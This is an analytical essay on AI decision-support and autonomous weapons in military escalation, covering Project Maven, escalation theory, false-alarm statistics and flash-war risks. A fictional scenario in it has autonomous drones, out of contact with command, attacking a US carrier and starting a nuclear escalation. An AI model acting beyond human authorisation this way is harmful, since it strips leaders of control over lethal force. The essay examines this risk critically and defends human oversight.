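# Escalation control and human moral responsibility in AI-assisted military decisions

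## AI in military decisions and the worry it raises

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, draft plans and watch for signs of attack. Some weapons can also select and strike a target without human approval. In most of these uses an officer still gives the order, but often relies on analysis produced by software and sometimes has only minutes to check it. Critics fear that conflicts may escalate faster and further than leaders intend, and that the people who order force may stop acting as if they are responsible for it.

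### Where AI enters

Drones and satellites record far more footage than analysts can watch. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to have software detect, tag and track objects and people in that footage. Cameron Stanley, who later led the project and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, explained in a public demonstration that people who stare at a screen for sixteen hours a day get tired and miss things (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

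Software that can mark objects can also rank them, and targeting systems compare sensor data with other records to list places or people that an officer may decide to attack. Other programs suggest which aircraft or missile should strike a given target. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can summarise reports and compare whole plans. Warning systems search radar and satellite data for signs that an enemy has launched an attack or is about to. Leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning, so a false alarm can do great harm.

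All of these are decision-support systems. The software sorts information or suggests actions, and a person makes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The distinction depends on who takes the last step and has little to do with how advanced the software is. The same image-recognition program can mark a tank on an analyst's screen or steer a drone that attacks the tank on its own.

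### One strike, from sensor to order

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is supplied by the US company Palantir, now covers most of the path from sensor to strike. In Stanley's demonstration, video and other feeds appear on one screen, where decision-makers used to consult eight or nine separate systems. Clicking on an object of interest turns it into a "detection", an entry in a workflow. The software then generates courses of action, and staff use it to find the aircraft, missile or other asset best placed to attack. Once someone selects an option, the user can go straight to what Stanley called "actioning" the target. According to DefenseScoop, the system has cut the time between sensor and shooter from hours to minutes or less.

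People act at several points in this sequence. Someone treats the object as worth pursuing, someone chooses among the options, and someone with the authority orders the attack. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of the demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East. But before the first click, the software has already marked some objects and passed over others, using data that may be fresh or years old. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues that AI can shape lethal force without pulling a trigger, because it affects what looks urgent, which places rise to the top of a list and which facts never appear. Hudson advocates new rules and was writing after the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, but this point does not depend on that case.

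*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. This average indicates how much checking the staffs had to share, but not how long any officer spent on any target, since many staffs work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

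### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers describe the human role in terms of a loop, the repeating cycle of observing a situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. For example, a warship's missile defences might wait for an officer to approve each shot, fire by themselves while the officer watches and can override them, or run with nobody watching.

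These boundaries blur in practice. An officer on the loop who has two seconds to notice an error and halt an attack is effectively out of it. Distance can have the same effect, as in a fictional 2027 crisis that James Johnson, a scholar of politics at the University of Aberdeen, described in a commentary for the European Leadership Network. Chinese drones attacking Taiwan receive a warning that a US carrier group poses an imminent threat. The drones are low on battery and out of contact with their command, and the decision to attack is left to them.

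A person can also be in the loop and contribute very little. Hudson argues that someone exercises no meaningful independent judgement when they see only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and have seconds to decide. This matters most for decision-support systems, which have a human in the loop by definition. Describing them as "human in the loop" therefore does not show whether that human is deciding anything.

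### Adoption in the United States by late 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, though formally changing the name requires an act of Congress.) In his strategy memorandum to commanders and senior officials (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the fit between what a system does and what the people behind it want. If Hegseth meant the term in this sense, he accepted some chance that military AI will do things nobody intended because he thought falling behind a rival would be worse.

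Hegseth ordered that the newest commercial models be in use within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not based in statute. One of seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Project Grant, concerns deterrence, a use of AI that goes well beyond choosing individual targets. The Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX* records that, in the speech launching the strategy, Hegseth also said the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks.

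In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, written for the National Defense University, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that the initiative reconfigures decision-making authority as well as adding new equipment. Some in the army are uneasy too. The editors of the *Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, want officers to lead the change but warn that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk".

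Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that by March every US combatant command, a headquarters that directs operations in a region or a field such as transport, was already using Maven. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had just ordered officials to make it a program of record, the Pentagon's term for an established programme with steady funding, by the end of September. Maven also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg (2026), although Hudson notes that Palantir later faced the task of removing Anthropic's technology. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by late September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level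 of the units its order covers.

Feinberg's order promised "clear lines of accountability" for the system. After a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November and removed most of its leadership from its website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the Maven programme. Someone may still have been in charge, but the public could not tell who answers for a system with more than 100,000 users.

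The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is less far along. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the forces. The United States rarely creates a command; the last was Space Command in 2019 (Reuters, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The new command needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Its start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass (Myers, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, 2026). U.S. Southern Command already has a smaller regional body with almost the same name, which it announced in April (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

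### The AI commander problem

Johnson (2023) gave the worry about these developments a name in *The AI Commander Problem*. According to its abstract, most of the debate until then had revolved around "killer robots", and the broader moral and psychological dilemmas of AI-enabled war had received less attention. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Johnson describes a growing belief that humans will soon be the weak point in a war of intelligent machines. Johnson writes that the logical end of this slippery slope is an AI commander in all but name, with "the act of killing – and thus the responsibility attached to agency" outsourced to machines. In *The AI Commander*, Johnson (2024) asks whether machines that make strategic decisions in place of humans would own those decisions.

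Johnson thinks AI could inadvertently become a strategic actor, without anyone putting a machine in command, as armed forces automate one part of the decision cycle after another. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2026) applies this concern to decision-support systems, where a person keeps the final say. The danger there comes from automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking), treating the machine like a person, and relying on it too much.

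This worry combines three claims: leaders' control over escalation weakens, responsibility shifts away from people, and this shift happens in small steps that are hard to stop. Each claim needs its own evidence because any of them could be true without the others. For example, a president might lose control of a crisis and still deserve all the blame for it, or officers might approve lists of targets with little scrutiny in a war that never spreads.

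Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The rest of Johnson's story about Taiwan shows how leaders might lose control of it. After the drones attack the carrier group, the Pentagon orders a limited strike on the naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing takes this as an attack on its deterrent, strikes US forces in Japan and Guam, and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii. Because the story is fiction, it shows only that such a chain of events is conceivable. Machines also make only some of the decisions. The drones attack the carrier group without human input, and during the American strike an AI co-pilot works out how to attack and sends drones to confuse the Chinese air defences. Human leaders start the war and order both the strike on the naval base and the nuclear detonation.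 Each side misreads the other, as leaders have done before without AI.

Johnson's claim about responsibility depends on the word "thus", which implies that when a machine does the killing, responsibility goes with the act. This may mean that no person any longer meets the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Or it may mean that people remain responsible but stop deliberating and answering as if they were, which is better called an abandonment of responsibility. Automation bias and over-reliance, the mechanisms in Johnson's 2026 article, point mainly to abandonment. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that much of the anxiety is misplaced, since artillery, strategic bombing and long-range precision weapons had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks remote killing is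 new, but it is weaker against worries about decision support, which affects how people choose a target as well as their distance from it. Johnson does not rest the case on distance either, since the commentary points out that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with their targets and that many suffer long-term mental health problems.

The history of Maven outwardly fits the worry about small steps. Software that tagged objects in video became a platform that recommends weapons, and the Pentagon now wants agents that work along the whole kill chain. Critics of US policy on autonomous weapons, writing in The Cipher Brief, expect this trend to continue. The policy forbids the use of lethal autonomous systems without a senior official's approval, but they think the speed of machine warfare could easily undo that safeguard. Still, a series of steps in one direction does not prove that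 each made the next more likely, or that the series ends with nobody taking responsibility. In the commentary, Johnson calls the drive to combine AI with military power "irreversible", but also recommends limiting the authority that commanders give to AI systems and having people approve critical decisions. That advice makes sense only if armed forces can still choose where to stop.

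## What escalation is and what controlling it requires

Leaders can choose where a conflict stops only if they can tell when it is escalating, and more bombing does not always mean escalation. Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College who once trained for nuclear operations, told Prospect magazine that a sudden Russian attack on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would be an escalation, while flying more air sorties over Ukraine would not really count.

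Strategists call the line between the two a threshold. Morgan, in *Dancing with the Bear*, a study of how NATO might keep a war with Russia limited, stresses that thresholds exist only in the minds of the parties. Everyone recognises some of them, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, but others matter greatly to one side while the other is unaware of them. During the Vietnam War, communist forces operated from Cambodia and Laos for several years, yet when US and South Vietnamese troops launched major operations there, even the American public saw this as a significant escalation.

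### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A government escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning to cripple the British economy. The gamble failed. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war much sooner than German leaders had expected.

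Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the people who take it do not expect the other side to see it as crossing a line. In late 1950, United Nations forces under American command drove the North Korean army out of South Korea and kept going north. American leaders considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the idea. Chinese leaders believed they had given a clear warning, and sent in their army. Two more years of war followed. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had triggered the intervention. Chinese records later suggested that the trigger was the crossing of the 38th parallel, far to the south.

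Accidental escalation comes from an act that no responsible leader intended, but the damage comes mostly from how leaders respond. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force deliberately bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. According to an article from the MIT Center for International Studies, history offers few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation.

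Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. A threat may deter a government from escalating deliberately, but it cannot deter leaders who do not realise they are about to escalate. Such leaders need to learn what the opponent cares about. Preventing accidents takes reliable equipment, good training and clear orders. These remedies can conflict, since keeping forces on high alert may deter an attack but also make an accident more likely.

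### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, a former nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, thought leaders could control a conflict even after it turned nuclear. His *On Escalation* (1965) describes a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis that neither side takes quite seriously to a "spasm" war with no restraint left. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups.

| Rungs | Group | Threshold below it | Example |
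|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | None | A solemn declaration |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Don't rock the boat | A show of force |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Nuclear war is unthinkable | Large conventional war |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | No nuclear use | A local nuclear strike meant as a warning |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Central sanctuary (homelands are off limits) | A strike on an empty part of the enemy's homeland |
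| 32–38 | Military central wars | Central war | An attack on missile forces that avoids cities |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | City targeting | Destroying cities in turn |

On Kahn's escalation ladder, a nuclear weapon can go off as early as rung 15, "barely nuclear war". Kahn put this rung below the "no nuclear use" threshold because he supposed that both sides might accept the explosion as an accident or a limited episode.

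Kahn meant the ladder as a tool for generating scenarios. In excerpts collected by the Hudson Institute, which he co-founded, he writes that many paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war but none is inevitable. Either side could usually win a limited conflict by trying harder if the other did not respond in kind, so fear of the response is the main restraint on each. This led Kahn to the idea of escalation dominance, an advantage over the opponent in some region of the ladder. A side that has it can raise the level of fighting at the enemy's expense, and the enemy should back down once it understands that it would gain nothing by going higher still.

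Morgan objects that the ladder works only if both sides can see each step, agree on where they stand and control their forces well enough to move up or down at will. In Korea and Vietnam, governments struggled even to tell whether a lull in the fighting was deliberate. Wars also spread into new countries, and a weaker side may prolong them, as North Vietnam did. Kahn knew much of this and devoted a chapter to the ladder's defects. Kevin Tebbit, who worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, told Prospect that British officials used to mock the ladder as "99 steps to Armageddon".

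### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked why anyone would believe a nuclear threat when carrying it out would be ruinous for the country that made it. A threat normally has to take the form "I will", because "I may" admits that the speaker can still back out. Schelling found an exception for threats that leave the final decision partly out of the threatener's hands.

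Schelling thought a crisis between nuclear powers worked like a standoff in a speeding car. A driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. A threat to crash on purpose would be hard to believe, but at that speed the car may crash whatever the driver wants. When the Soviet Union acted aggressively, American forces went on alert, which raised the chance that a false alarm, a mechanical fault or somebody's panic would start a war. Moscow therefore had reason to hold back even if it was sure that no American president would choose all-out war.

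Schelling also worked out when such a threat is worth making. Suppose the opponent gains 1 by defying it without disaster and loses X if disaster follows. If π is the chance that defiance leads to disaster, the opponent does better to comply once π is above 1/(1 + X). The threatener gains 1 from compliance and loses Y in a disaster. But disaster may also happen before the opponent has had time to comply. Schelling put the chance of this at aπ, where a is the ratio of this risk to the risk from defiance. The threat is then worth making only if π is below 1/(a(1 + Y)).

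Suppose that each side would lose nine times what is at stake in a disaster, so that X and Y are both 9. If a is one half, any π between 10 and 20 per cent will work. If a rises to 1, the upper limit falls to 10 per cent, the same as the lower limit, and no such threat is worth making. So even a government willing to gamble has a reason to keep its forces from firing by mistake, because it wants the risk to depend on what its opponent does.

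Kahn wanted leaders to control the level of violence, whereas Schelling's strategist can control only the odds of all-out war, and only roughly. Schelling wrote that the aim in a limited war may be to keep the risk of all-out war "within moderate limits above zero". If both sides knew that they could stop at any level of violence they liked, there would be no such risk, and therefore no threat. Their views overlapped, however, since Kahn also described crises as a "competition in risk-taking" and admitted that nobody really knows how likely things are to go wrong.

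History gives some support to each. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy warned the Soviet ambassador that the president might not be able to hold back an attack on Cuba for much longer, and Moscow gave way. Yet according to Morgan, the crisis frightened both governments so much that they avoided direct confrontation for the rest of the Cold War. Morgan also reports that from the late 1990s a growing number of Pentagon war games ended in uncontrolled escalation, though the scenarios called for only limited intervention against much weaker opponents. Analysts first blamed overaggressive players or futuristic weapons, but the escalation kept happening with different players and scenarios. War games are not wars, but these results are a reason to doubt that escalation can be steered. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does little to remove that doubt because, as Schelling remarked,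 surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

### What leaders need in order to keep control

Escalation control is the ability of leaders to keep a conflict from growing beyond what they intend, and to stop it. Reversing Morgan's objections to the escalation ladder gives most of the requirements for this control.

To control escalation, leaders need accurate information about their own forces, the enemy's forces and the enemy's thresholds for escalation. AI could help with the first two because it can search far more data than any staff, but it can also draw on biased data, fabricate information and make errors that people cannot find. Thresholds are harder to judge. In NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence site for purely practical reasons, and Serb leaders took this as a major escalation. Software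 that recommends whichever weapon is best placed to hit a target could easily repeat that mistake unless it has information about how the other side would interpret the weapon's use.

Leaders also need time, above all to question the first report. Faster analysis can give them more time, but they lose it again if each side uses its software to act sooner. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) compares highly optimised decision-making to the supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic because they had no slack. For a government deciding whether to use force, slack means room to deliberate, even if that is less efficient.

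A limited attack stays limited only if the opponent can recognize it as limited. The historian Beatrice Heuser told Prospect that the Cold War record makes it "very questionable" to assume this will happen, and leaders who are convinced that every move is a trick will misread even a friendly one. AI could perhaps suggest how a move will look to the opponent. But autonomous weapons add a new ambiguity, because the opponent may look for a human intention behind an attack that no person intended.

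Forces must also do what leaders want. People disobey, panic and take revenge, and generals seize opportunities without orders. Machines have none of these motives, but they can still follow their programming in situations its designers never imagined, and a drone that has lost radio contact cannot receive new orders.

Finally, controlling escalation requires a way to stop the fighting. Kahn observed that one side can start a quarrel alone but that it usually takes two to make an agreement. Both governments need a way to communicate, terms they can accept and enough authority over their forces to make a ceasefire hold. AI might help monitor a ceasefire. An order to stand down could reach a networked force in seconds, but it would not reach machines that are out of contact.

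### Johnson's Taiwan crisis, move by move

These conditions fail one after another in the fictional 2027 crisis in James Johnson's commentary for the European Leadership Network. The first escalation is a deliberate human decision. President Xi Jinping, ailing and anxious to secure a place in history, chooses to invade Taiwan. AI helps the invasion go well. Stealth fighters and semi-autonomous drones destroy the island's air defences, and another swarm uses up most of its remaining missile defences.

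The clash with the American carrier is harder to classify. The airborne drones decide to attack after a warning from Chinese underwater drones, while the carrier's defences detect aggressive behaviour by Chinese torpedo drones. The carrier lures them away with decoys and then tries to destroy them, and the swarm overwhelms its defences. On the Chinese side this is accidental escalation, since no leader ordered an attack on an American carrier. It could have happened without a malfunction, because somebody had made such an accident possible by sending out armed drones that could attack on their own once they lost contact. If the carrier's pre-emptive fire helped to provoke the swarm, the clash also resembles inadvertent escalation, except that no Chinese officer was there to misread the carrier's actions.

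The US strike on the submarine base at Yulin, on Hainan Island, is a deliberate escalation because it hits Chinese territory. The nuclear side of the escalation is inadvertent, because the Pentagon intends only to weaken China's command and control, but Beijing sees a threat to its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in the 1980s that NATO could frighten Moscow in the same way by attacking Soviet missile submarines in a conventional war. The American bomber's AI co-pilot selects weapons and timings, but it works from a list of targets that people approved beforehand, so better software would not have corrected the choice of base.

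China's last two moves are both deliberate. Attacking US forces in Japan brings the war to Japanese soil, and the pulse from the nuclear detonation off Hawaii is meant to knock out electronics on nearby ships and aircraft without directly damaging the islands. The detonation resembles rung 18 on Kahn's escalation ladder, a spectacular show of force that does no obvious damage, three rungs below the first openly deliberate nuclear attack. An American president whose ships had been disabled might well place it higher on the ladder. Johnson argues that the disaster happened because neither side understood the other's signals, red lines or escalation ladder, so neither could show that its actions were limited and meant to make the other back down.

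AI matters mainly in the attack on the carrier, and even that attack could have come from a submarine captain out of radio contact. The drones make such an attack more likely because China has given many machines the authority to attack. They also make it harder to explain afterwards. Washington reacts as though Beijing had intended the attack, and Johnson includes no scene in which anyone in Beijing disowns it or anyone in Washington asks about it.

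### Why control is also a duty

A government might want to control escalation out of self-interest, but the just war tradition, a long-running body of thought about when force is justified, also gives it a moral reason. Renic discusses two of the tradition's principles. The first is that a government should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, since even a just war ruins innocent lives on a large scale and a hopeless one does so without achieving its aim. The second, more recent principle covers force short of war, such as a drone strike, a special-forces raid or a temporary no-fly zone. It requires leaders to weigh the probability of escalation and discourages limited strikes that are likely to grow into open war. Daniel Brunstetter, whose work Renic draws on, calls this a "presumption against escalation".

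The argument for the second principle is that limited force is easier to justify than war because it does less harm. If a strike will probably start a war, it loses that justification, however accurately it hits its target. A leader therefore has to estimate the risk of war before ordering a strike. That risk depends on the conditions of control, so a government that sends out forces it cannot recall, or has no way of talking to its opponent, may be doing wrong before anything has happened. In Johnson's story, keeping the strike on Yulin small did not settle whether it was right, and someone also had to consider how Beijing would see it.

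This is hard to reconcile with Schelling's strategy of deliberately raising the risk of escalation. Its defenders can reply that a small risk may prevent a larger war. But that defense depends on estimating the risks correctly, and the people who would die if the estimate is wrong had no say in it.

Both principles have critics. The US Catholic bishops accepted in 1983 that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be right. Others object that special rules for limited force make such force too easy to justify. Renic has some sympathy with this objection but still thinks the escalation principle is valuable.

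### Whether AI can make the estimates

Both principles require forecasts, and people are bad at making them. Renic concedes that belligerents have always overestimated their chances, and that in February 2022 Russian and Western experts alike widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Leaders have also gone to war out of fear, frustration or revenge. Software does not have these motives and is not subject to groupthink. Holmes and Wheeler, whom Renic cites, suggest that combining software's analysis with human emotional intelligence could help leaders in a nuclear crisis understand each other and avoid escalation.

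Renic is not persuaded, because a program that learns from past wars needs data on which of them succeeded, and there is no common measure of success. For Ukraine, success might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land it has lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Morale, will and luck are also hard to quantify. American officials in Vietnam relied heavily on statistics such as enemy body counts and underestimated how long the other side would keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, a program would probably have predicted NATO's quick victory correctly, but the country fell apart afterwards. Renic's deeper worry is that leaders with a confident forecast of victory will stop asking what sort of peace they are fighting for.

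These examples do not show that AI would forecast worse than people, because human analysts made the mistakes in Vietnam and Ukraine. A fair comparison would test people and a program on the same cases. Software also does not force anyone to define success narrowly, since a staff could request separate forecasts of victory and its aftermath. Renic's argument is stronger as a warning about how leaders will treat a program's forecasts.

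Escalation is probably the harder of the two to predict. Nobody has data on how a war between two nuclear powers unfolds. Governments often do not know how they will react to an attack until it comes, so the threshold that a program is meant to find may not exist yet. Stating the risk of escalation as a precise percentage would hide this uncertainty.

Renic also worries about action bias, the tendency to do something when doing nothing would be better, as when football goalkeepers dive for a penalty they might have saved by standing still. A system that keeps suggesting actions to officials could encourage that tendency. Before governments rely on such systems, Renic wants them to identify the points at which people would become unable or disinclined to overrule the software.

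## Whether machine speed weakens control in a crisis

Many critics of military AI think that in a crisis, officials will not have time to find out that a program is wrong and overrule it. They argue that machines act, or advise people to act, faster than anyone can verify the information behind the action, and that leaders who cannot verify it do not really control what happens next. A government that stops to verify also risks losing ground to a rival that does not. The critics conclude that as armed forces come to rely on fast machines, leaders lose control of crises without anyone deciding to give it up.

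Machines work faster than people, but whether people have too little time to check depends on the source of the time pressure. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish inherent from induced shortages of time. An inherent shortage occurs in a nuclear attack, because a missile usually hits less than 30 minutes after launch and the government under attack cannot extend that time. Commanders induce a shortage when they expect staff to keep pace with a machine, as Israeli commanders allegedly did in Gaza, and they could end it by asking for fewer targets or assigning more people. Evidence that staff are hurried therefore does not show that the machine's speed made the hurry unavoidable.

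People can have some control over a weapon without checking each action as it happens. A ship's captain cannot examine each radar return before the guns fire at an incoming missile, but still has some control if engineers have tested the guns thoroughly and the crew has limited where the guns may fire. This approach works for situations that the testers foresaw, but it works badly for a nuclear crisis because, as *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out, there is little data on nuclear war with which to train a system.

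The claim that rivalry rewards speed is the least certain. It holds for two ships firing at each other, and Hegseth extends it to military AI in general in his memorandum, using the slogan "speed wins". But in a crisis, a government that waits an hour may lose nothing, or may lose most of its missiles.

### What an alarm is worth

Checking an alarm matters so much because real attacks are rare. A warning system might detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm in only one watch out of 10,000. Even so, if the chance of an attack during any one watch is one in a million, an alarm means only about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

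Over 100 million watches, for example, about 100 attacks would occur. The system would detect 99 of them, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Suppose staff check every alarm against a separate sensor, which confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms. They then check against another sensor that is just as good.

| Stage | Real attacks still flagged | False alarms still flagged | Chance that an attack is real |
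|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| One check confirms it | 98 | 100 | about 50% |
| Two checks confirm it | 97 | 1 | about 99% |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. Before the alarm, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 1,000,000. The alarm multiplies them by 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900, which makes them about 1 to 101. Each confirmation then multiplies them by 0.99/0.01, or 99.

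A government that retaliated at the first alarm would launch about a hundred times by mistake for every real attack it answered. If it waited for one check, about half of its launches would be mistakes. With two watches a day, a false alarm would occur roughly every 14 years, pass one check every 1,400 years and pass two checks every 137,000 years. Using two checks would have a small drawback, since the government would miss three attacks in a hundred instead of one.

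All this assumes the checks are independent. If half of the false alarms came from a fault that also made the first checking sensor wrongly confirm them, the chance of attack after one confirmation would be only about 2 per cent. Having a second program review the same faulty data may take time and add almost no new evidence.

### Petrov in 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a report could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation.

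It was reasonable for Petrov to doubt the alarm. Nuclear attacks are so rare that an alarm alone is weak evidence of one. Petrov later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, too few for a real first strike. The exact probabilities are unknown, but a malfunction might have been, for example, a hundred times more likely than a real attack to produce a warning of so few missiles. In that case, even an officer who had first put the chance of attack at 50 per cent should have lowered it to about 1 per cent.

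Soviet fears in that period had the opposite effect. The government had built a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to another scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Such a bias can make false alarms more believable, even when the sensor is good. If officers believed that the chance of attack in any one watch was one in 10,000, the imaginary alarm above would lead them to put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent, even with the same equipment.

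Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, is the usual example of why a person should stay in the loop. The episode shows that a delay for human judgement can prevent a catastrophe that an automatic response would have caused. It does not show that people are good at telling real alarms from false ones, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in that position will trust the machine out of automation bias.

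### Automated systems reacting to each other

A delay for human judgement does not help if the exchange is over before anyone can act. This fear underlies the term "flash war", a conflict that escalates through the reactions of automated systems before people can step in. The name echoes the "flash crash" on the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

That crash began with a large sale of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, traded the falling contracts back and forth, and prices fell further. Schwartz and Horowitz put the loss at around a trillion dollars within minutes, though the market recovered. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes the trading programs as the main drivers of the crash but also calls its definitive cause elusive. People did not stop the slide,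 and some investors made it worse by selling as well.

In a military version, a patrol aircraft from country A might carry software that jams any radar tracking it. Country B's air-defence software treats jamming as the start of a raid and switches on the radars that guide its missiles. A's software classifies those radars as an imminent threat and fires at them. B's software then fires at every aircraft from A within range. Each rule is sensible by itself, but engineers in either country could test their own system for years without seeing this sequence, because it also depends on the other country's secret rules.

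Speed alone does not cause escalation, but it leaves leaders less time to stop it. Suppose that each move is r times as strong as the move it answers. If r is 0.9, the exchange dies away, however fast the machines are. If r is 1.1, the 25th move is about ten times as strong as the first. Reaching that point takes more than three weeks at one move a day, which gives leaders many chances to intervene, but less than half a minute at one move a second. Fast machines are therefore most dangerous when their designers have made them answer each move with a stronger one, even if only slightly stronger.

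The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law thinks designers will probably give military AI the sole goal of winning, because that is the purpose of military systems. It compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A system whose only goal is to win a battle may recommend the strongest available move and start a wider war. Designers could penalize the system for widening the conflict, but they would have to define "widening" in terms a program can measure, and the thresholds that matter are the ones the opponent's leaders have in mind.

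The stock market is an imperfect model for a military crisis. Trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, whereas decision-support systems leave the order to a person, which slows each side's response. Missiles also take time to arrive, and armed forces run out of them. A flash war is therefore less likely than a flash crash, but it would be worse if it happened. Share prices can recover within hours, but nobody can undo a nuclear strike. A stock exchange can also halt all trading at once, and no comparable body can stop the states in a war.

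After 2010, equity markets introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading when a price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for war. Under a treaty, every side's systems would track measures such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons. If these rose too fast, the systems would pause or reduce offensive operations on all sides but continue reconnaissance. An aggressor might still seize what it wanted while staying under the limit, and the Center accepts that defenders could suffer short-term defeats. A count of troops and fronts could also miss a change that alarms the enemy, such as the use of cruise missiles in Bosnia in 1995. Above all, each side would have to trust its enemies' systems to hold back their attacks when the limit was reached.

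### The pressure to strike first

Leaders may also act too soon even without an automated exchange. Suppose two countries, A and B, each have missiles and command posts that a surprise attack could destroy. If A's leaders think B is about to attack, they may prefer to strike while they still can. B's leaders know this, so any sign of fear in A gives them a reason to strike even sooner, and A's leaders know that too. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can grow even when both governments would much prefer peace.

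A simple comparison shows when the temptation to strike first becomes dangerous. Suppose a country would suffer harm F in a war it starts and harm S if the enemy strikes first. Let p be the chance that the enemy is about to attack, and assume that if it is not, waiting preserves peace. The expected harm is then pS from waiting and F from striking first, so a strike looks better once p is above F/S. If a first strike would disarm the enemy so thoroughly that F is a tenth of S, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough. If both countries can absorb an attack and still retaliate, F is close to S, and a strike looks better only when an attack is nearly certain.

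AI could affect both sides of this comparison. Schwartz and Horowitz mention work on how it might help to track nuclear-armed submarines, which have been among the hardest weapons to destroy in a first strike. If that succeeded, F/S would fall and leaders would need less evidence to attack. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles shorten the warning of an attack, which leaves less time to check whether the warning is real. If the threshold were 10 per cent, the imaginary alarm alone would not justify a strike. A single confirmation would take it past the threshold, even though half of the alarms confirmed in this way would still be false.

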